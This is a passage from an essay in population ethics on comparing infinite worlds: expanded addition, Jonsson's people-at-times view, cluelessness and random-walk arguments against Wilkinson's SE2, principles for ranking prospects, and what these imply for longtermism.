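The edge of Cain's sphere moves half a foot a year, since the diameter grows by a foot each year. If we treat a foot of space as equal to a year of time, v is 0.5. If we treat a foot as equal to a decade, v is 5.

| Units | v | Share inside the zone | World that ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet and years | 0.5 | 30% | Suffering spreads |
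| Feet and decades | 5 | 87% | Happiness spreads |

In the first row, 70 percent of the region is outside the zone, so expanded addition ranks the world in which everyone ends up suffering forever as better. Moving the starting point does not change this verdict, because the effect of the move grows only in proportion to the radius, while that world's lead grows with the square of the radius. In the second row, changing only the unit of time reverses the verdict. If people are spread evenly through three-dimensional space, as in Cain's original case, the shares inside the zone are about 4 and 75 percent, and the verdict again reverses.

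The ranking therefore depends on the exchange rate between distance and duration. Wilkinson's 2022 paper sets this rate by the speed of light, which is less arbitrary than using feet and years. But at this rate, any zone that spreads more slowly than light has v below 1 and fills less than half of the region. If we use the rate with SE1 or SE2, the world in which suffering spreads ranks higher however fast the suffering spreads.

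One could instead require agreement at every rate. Askell applies a version of expansionism with this requirement, based on work by Frank Arntzenius, and finds that it ranks neither sphere world above the other. She considers this more plausible than preferring the spread of suffering. The requirement would also keep the verdict in Firing Line, which is the same at every rate. It seems sensible, but it makes the ranking less complete, and completeness was the main advantage of expanded addition over Pareto for persons.

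Cain concedes that immortality matters here. If everyone lives for exactly eighty years and new generations replace the old, both acts lead to infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. He says confining the suffering to the sphere then seems preferable, at least at first glance. Expanded addition ranks that option higher when distance and time are measured in feet and years, but still ranks it lower in feet and decades.

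### People at times

Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, seeks a compromise between using persons and using times as locations. On this view, a location is "the person born at time t", whoever that is. Jonsson bases this on Derek Parfit's view that, when a choice changes which people will exist, that fact alone makes no moral difference.

In a case called Ordeal, one person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good:

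| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −2 | 4 | | | 2 |
| Second person | | −8 | 16 | | 8 |
| Third person | | | −32 | 64 | 32 |
| Fourth person | | | | −128 | 128 |
| Everyone | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

The fourth person's life continues into a fifth period, worth 256. Every life is good overall, but the total for every period is negative, so adding by periods ranks Ordeal below a world where everyone has 0. Jonsson counts whole lives and ranks Ordeal above that world. The conflict arises only because the amounts keep growing. If every life consisted of −2 followed by 4, every period after the first would total +2.

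Expanded addition could use the same remedy, by placing the whole value of a life at the place and time of birth. Wilkinson's definitions already let a single point represent a person's position. The remedy would not work for the case of Cain's immortals, because their lives have infinite value and local values have to be ordinary numbers.

Jonsson's view also ranks worlds that have no people in common. Suppose conserving a resource gives successive generations 2, 2, 2, 2, … while depleting it gives them 3, 3, 1, 1, …, with different people in each world. Existing rules that use persons as locations cannot compare these worlds. Jonsson's view ranks conservation higher because everyone born from the third period on has more than their counterpart under depletion, and expanded addition gives the same ranking.

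Pareto over persons remains a problem for Jonsson, as a case from Askell shows. A freezer contains infinitely many fertilised eggs, and an island has room for one person at a time. Life there is worth 2 in good periods and 1 in poor ones. On Jonsson's view, it is better for every second period to be good than for only every fourth to be. But if only every fourth period is good, one can thaw the eggs in an order that makes some people better off than they would be in the other case, and nobody worse off. The case has the same structure as The Shuffle, with periods instead of places in a line.

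Jonsson responds that Pareto over persons has odd results of its own. Let poor and good periods alternate, and compare two orders of thawing:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | … |
| First order | egg 1 | egg 2 | egg 3 | egg 4 | egg 5 | egg 6 | egg 7 | egg 8 | … |
| Second order | egg 3 | egg 1 | egg 5 | egg 2 | egg 7 | egg 4 | egg 9 | egg 6 | … |

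The person from egg 1 gets a good period instead of a poor one, and everyone else does as well as before. Pareto over persons therefore implies that the second order is better, although conditions on the island have not changed. Jonsson thinks the order should not matter. A defender of the person-based view can answer that someone does benefit and no one else is worse off.

Wilkinson suggests that Pareto over persons might break ties between worlds that are equal by position. This would rank the second order above the first, but it would also disturb other ties. A third order could give every odd-numbered egg a good period and every even-numbered egg a poor one. All three orders have the same pattern of value over time, so expanded addition ranks them equally. If the second order ranks above the first, the third cannot tie with both. Since Pareto over persons does not compare the third with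 either, the amended rule would leave at least one pair of worlds incomparable despite their identical patterns of value.

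## Unpredictable effects and the case for longtermism

The choice between saving one person and saving five was artificially simple because the two worlds differed only in what happened to six people, whereas real acts keep changing the future. Wilkinson borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which you help an elderly person across a busy road. This briefly delays several drivers, who then delay others. One of these people conceives a child that evening, and even a moment's delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. That child is a different person from the one who would otherwise have existed, and their life changes the timing of other conceptions, and so on without end.

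The changes would continue even if humanity died out. In a talk to the effective altruism community, Wilkinson explained that one person's movements slightly alter the gravitational forces between Earth and the other planets. This typically shifts Earth by about a metre after 170 million years, and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

Nobody can predict whether such changes will do more good or more harm. In a finite world, the chance that an act turns out better than its alternative therefore approaches 50 percent as the effects accumulate, however much good it does at first. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves answers that we should choose by expected value. If the unpredictable effects are as likely to be good as bad, they average out to zero, and the choice depends on the predictable benefit. In an infinite world, there may be no fact about which outcome is better,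 and the expected total is infinite or undefined.

### Writing or Netflix

Wilkinson tests expanded addition on a case called Writing or Netflix. Rita can spend the next hour finishing an ethics paper or watching television. If she finishes the paper, a policymaker will read it and increase funding for an aid programme, which will save k people from painful deaths. Her choice also changes the rest of history at random.

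The model has one random difference per unit of time, always at the same place. The differences X₁, X₂, X₃, … are independent and follow the same probability distribution, which is symmetric about zero. At radius n, the cumulative sum in favour of writing is

S(n) = k + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ.

This is a random walk, a quantity that changes by a random step each time. Symmetric walks of this kind are recurrent, meaning that with probability 1 they keep returning to zero. A larger k only moves the starting point, so saving a million people would not prevent the returns. The swings also grow without limit. If the steps have standard deviation σ, the walk keeps reaching about σ√(2n log log n) on either side of zero, according to an appendix to *Strong positive recurrence and exponential mixing for diffeomorphisms* (2025).

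Neither world stays ahead of the other, so SE1 does not rank them. In the finite case, each act has about an even chance of turning out better, but under SE1 that chance is zero for both.

### Why the area does not settle

SE2 uses the area under the cumulative sum, and Wilkinson claims in both the paper and the talk that this area is certain to go to plus infinity or minus infinity. Rita could not know which, but one of the two worlds would be better.

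The claim does not follow from the paper's argument. The paper correctly states that, for any fixed bounds, the probability that the area lies between them goes to 0 as the radius grows. But an area can be far from zero at almost every radius and still keep changing sign. The random walk is a counterexample, because the probability that S(n) lies between any fixed bounds also goes to 0, yet S(n) keeps returning to zero. In the talk, Wilkinson adds that a random walk is sure to spend more of its time on one side of zero. Over a given long stretch it usually does, but the favoured side changes as the stretch gets longer.

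The weighted form of the area shows what happens. At radius R it is

A(R) = kR + (R − 1)X₁ + (R − 2)X₂ + …, up to the last difference inside the ball.

The benefit contributes k × R. If each difference has variance σ², the random part has a variance of about σ²R³/3, so its typical size is σR^1.5/√3. (Finite variance is a mild assumption, since the talk takes the value of a life to lie between a minimum and a maximum.) Suppose Rita would save five people, and each later difference is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

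| Radius | Area from the benefit | Typical size of the random part | Chance that the area favours television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 570 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 580,000 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 580 million | 49.7% |

These figures each describe a single radius. The ratio A(R)/R^1.5 shows what happens in the long run. At large radii it has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding 1, and this chance does not shrink as R grows, so there is at least a 4 percent chance that the ratio keeps exceeding 1 at ever larger radii. Changing k, or any finite number of the differences, changes the area by at most a multiple of R, which becomes negligible beside R^1.5. How high the ratio keeps reaching therefore does not depend on any finite set of differences. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, the probability that the ratio keeps exceeding 1 is then either 0 or 1, and since this probability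 is at least 4 percent, it must be 1.

The same argument works for any other height, and for any depth below zero. So, with probability 1, the area rises above every height and falls below every depth infinitely often. It neither tends to positive or negative infinity nor stays bounded, so SE2 does not rank Rita's two outcomes either.

Wilkinson is right that the area, unlike the walk, does not keep returning to zero. When the differences are +1 or −1, the area at whole-number radii lands between any two fixed bounds only finitely often, so it eventually changes sign only by jumping over the whole interval around zero. Taking the area a second time would not help, because this multiplies both the benefit's contribution and the random part by roughly R, so the random part is still larger by a factor of about √R. If the effects spread through space as well as time, the number of random differences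 grows faster and the benefit matters even less.

This result weakens Wilkinson's case against rival views, because he uses chaos to reject them in the talk. Some views rank outcomes only by how many people have each level of welfare. In a chaotic infinite world, every outcome has infinitely many people at every level, so these views rank all outcomes equally. Views that include Pareto over persons and disregard position make the outcomes incomparable, by the same reasoning as in Firing Line. Expanded addition was supposed to do better in these cases. Wilkinson's manuscript *Chaos, add infinitum* also offers a solution, though it has "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works". But the calculation above applies to SE2 in both the original paper and Wilkinson's 2022 restatement.

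### Comparing prospects instead of outcomes

Rita does not have to know how things will turn out in order to choose. She can compare prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson propose a principle called Sum of Value-Probability Differences, which extends Sum of Differences to prospects. For each location l and each possible amount of value v, take the probability that l has value v under the first option and subtract the probability under the second. Multiply the result by v, and add up all the terms. The first option is better if

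Σ v × (P1(V(l) = v) − P2(V(l) = v)) > 0,

provided, as with Sum of Differences, that the order of adding does not matter.

Their example depends on a fair coin:

| Option | Coin | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First | Tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Tails | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

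The first option turns out infinitely better if the coin lands heads, and the second does if it lands tails. But each later location has an equal chance of 1 or 0 under both options, so those locations don't affect the comparison. The first three locations have a total expected value of 3 under the first option and 2 under the second, so the first option is better.

The principle also ranks Rita's options. As far as she can tell, each later location has the same chance of each amount of value whether she writes or watches television. The only remaining difference is the k lives, so writing is better.

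### When every prospect improves but every outcome is worse

Sum of Value-Probability Differences is cautious because it requires the same answer in every order of adding. Stronger rules for prospects can conflict. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, illustrates this with a case called Egregious Energy. A new energy source will bring a limited period of benefits, followed by pollution that harms people forever, though less and less. The longer the source takes to start working, the longer the benefits last. All values are relative to not using it:

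| Possible outcome | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| Expected value for each person | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

Using the energy source gives everyone a positive expected value, so it is better under a rule that Wilkinson calls Local Expectations, versions of which Frank Arntzenius, Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham each proposed. But every possible outcome contains a finite benefit and an infinite total harm, because the pollution harms infinitely many groups of people and each group loses 1 unit in total. Using the energy source is therefore worse under the principle of Guaranteed Betterness, under which an option is better if all its possible outcomes are better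 than all those of the alternative.

Wilkinson sides with Guaranteed Betterness, arguing that a decision theory should help us get better outcomes and that the ranking of prospects should be based on the ranking of worlds. Someone who cares most about what each person can reasonably hope for may prefer Local Expectations, because rejecting the energy source makes every individual's prospects worse. Wilkinson concedes that intuitions may differ.

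His alternative, Expectations of Differences, measures each possible world by its total difference from a baseline world, then weights these totals by their probabilities. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … or 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …. With the second world as the baseline, the totals are 5 and 0, so the gamble is worth 2.5. A world with 1 everywhere is worth 2 on the same scale, so the gamble is better. A stronger version needs only rough comparisons between the differences, but it still depends on a ranking of the possible worlds. Wilkinson says that, combined with SE2, it can compare the options in almost every realistic decision. Since SE2 does not rank outcomes like Rita's, this claim fails too.

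The argument for Guaranteed Betterness also creates a difficulty for Rita. If she accepts expanded addition, she knows in advance that writing will not lead to a better outcome than television, because the outcomes are almost certain to be incomparable. Under Sum of Value-Probability Differences, she should still write. Writing will not lead to a worse outcome either, and it is hard to believe that saving k lives gives her no reason to act. But this reason has to come from the prospects rather than from a ranking of the worlds.

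### Finite and infinite stakes

Longtermism is the view that the value of our options depends mainly on their effects on the far future. The simplest argument for it is based on adding up value impartially and weighting it by probability. The future could contain so many people that even a small change in its chances of going well outweighs almost anything we can do for people now.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that this argument survives if our predictable effects are finite. The universe will probably run down until it can no longer support ordinary life, and our effects can't spread faster than light, so we may be able to affect only a finite amount of ordinary life. If random fluctuations keep producing conscious brains forever after that, our acts may change which ones appear. But we have no evidence that any particular brain is more likely under one option than under another. We can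 therefore ignore these brains and reason as if only the part of the universe that we predictably affect existed.

On some speculative theories, our actions have infinite predictable effects. Our descendants might create new universes, or build computers that simulate infinitely many minds. By helping humanity survive, we would raise the probability of all those lives. If those lives were certain to be good, raising their probability from 50 to 51 percent would add 0.01 of a life's value, in expectation, at each of infinitely many locations, which outweighs any finite benefit. These possibilities strengthen the case for longtermism, since almost all of the effects would be in the far future.

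A choice may also affect how well the infinite population lives. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that everyone in it has a value of 2 and a 5 percent chance that everyone has a value of 1, and we can change these chances to 5.1 and 4.9 percent. This is clearly an improvement, but Sum of Value-Probability Differences does not rank the two options because the sum has infinitely many positive and negative terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring every value from a baseline of 1. The negative terms become zero, leaving a gain of 0.001 for each person.

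No baseline helps when some locations gain and others lose. In one of their examples, an infinite future population will have welfare levels of either

2, 6, 2, 6, 2, 6, … or  
3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, …

depending on its institutions, and we can raise the probability of the first future from 50 to 51 percent. If many choices about the long term are like this, most of our options may be incomparable, and the argument for longtermism fails.

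Expanded addition could help here. If the locations are evenly spaced in time, the cumulative sum of the first future's value minus the second's is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, …, which stays above zero from the fourth period on. So the first future is better, and a 51 percent chance of it is better than a 50 percent chance. This depends on the spacing, though. If three people who would have 2 or 3 were born for every one who would have 6 or 4, the second future would be better.

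Unlike Rita's benefit, this lead also persists despite chaotic effects. It grows by 0.5 per period on average, while independent random differences add up only in proportion to the square root of the number of periods. If a typical random difference is 10, then after 10,000 periods the expected lead is 5,000 and the random differences total about 1,000. With probability 1, the first future eventually takes a permanent lead. Expanded addition can therefore rank outcomes that differ permanently in average value, but not those that differ by a single benefit and endless chaos.

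SE2 does less well with a population whose lives are alternately worth 1 and −1. Compared with no population at all, the cumulative sum is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the area grows by half a unit per period on average. SE2 therefore ranks the population's existence as better, by a margin equal to half a good life. If the first life were bad, the ranking would reverse. It is hard to see why the value of an endless civilisation should depend on whether its first life is good or bad, and random differences would outweigh such a small margin anyway.

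### Acting as if the future were finite

Michelle Hutchinson, responding to Wilkinson's talk, suggested that we could act on the chance that the world is finite. If everything is incomparable in an infinite world, the chance that the world is infinite gives us no guidance, but the chance that it is finite still gives us reason to save more people. Wilkinson replied, "Maybe."

The suggestion needs a further principle, that incomparable outcomes in one possible situation do not cancel a clear preference in another. This seems reasonable but does not follow from ordinary expected value theory, in which an undefined term makes the whole sum undefined. The suggestion also works only if infinite worlds provide no reason to prefer either option. If one option raises the chance of an infinitely better future, that possibility outweighs the finite one.

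Even a finite future might not have a usable expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution, such as a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are too likely for the average to be defined. Expected value theory alone would then rank no real option above any other.

Another response is to discount future value merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future with constant yearly value is worth about 100 times a single year. Rita's outcomes also become comparable, because the discounted random differences have a finite total. If she would save five people and each yearly difference is +1 or −1, writing has about a 76 percent chance of turning out better.

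But discounting makes longtermism much harder to defend. At the same rate, one life now counts as much as about 21,000 lives in a thousand years. Discounting also violates Finite Anonymity, which Tarsney and Wilkinson consider a more serious problem than the difficulties of extending impartial addition to infinite worlds. They say the same of counting only people who will exist whatever we do and of ignoring very small probabilities, which would both also weaken the case for longtermism. Time discounting does not remove every infinity either. If space is infinite, infinitely many people may be alive at once, so one would have to discount for distance as well.
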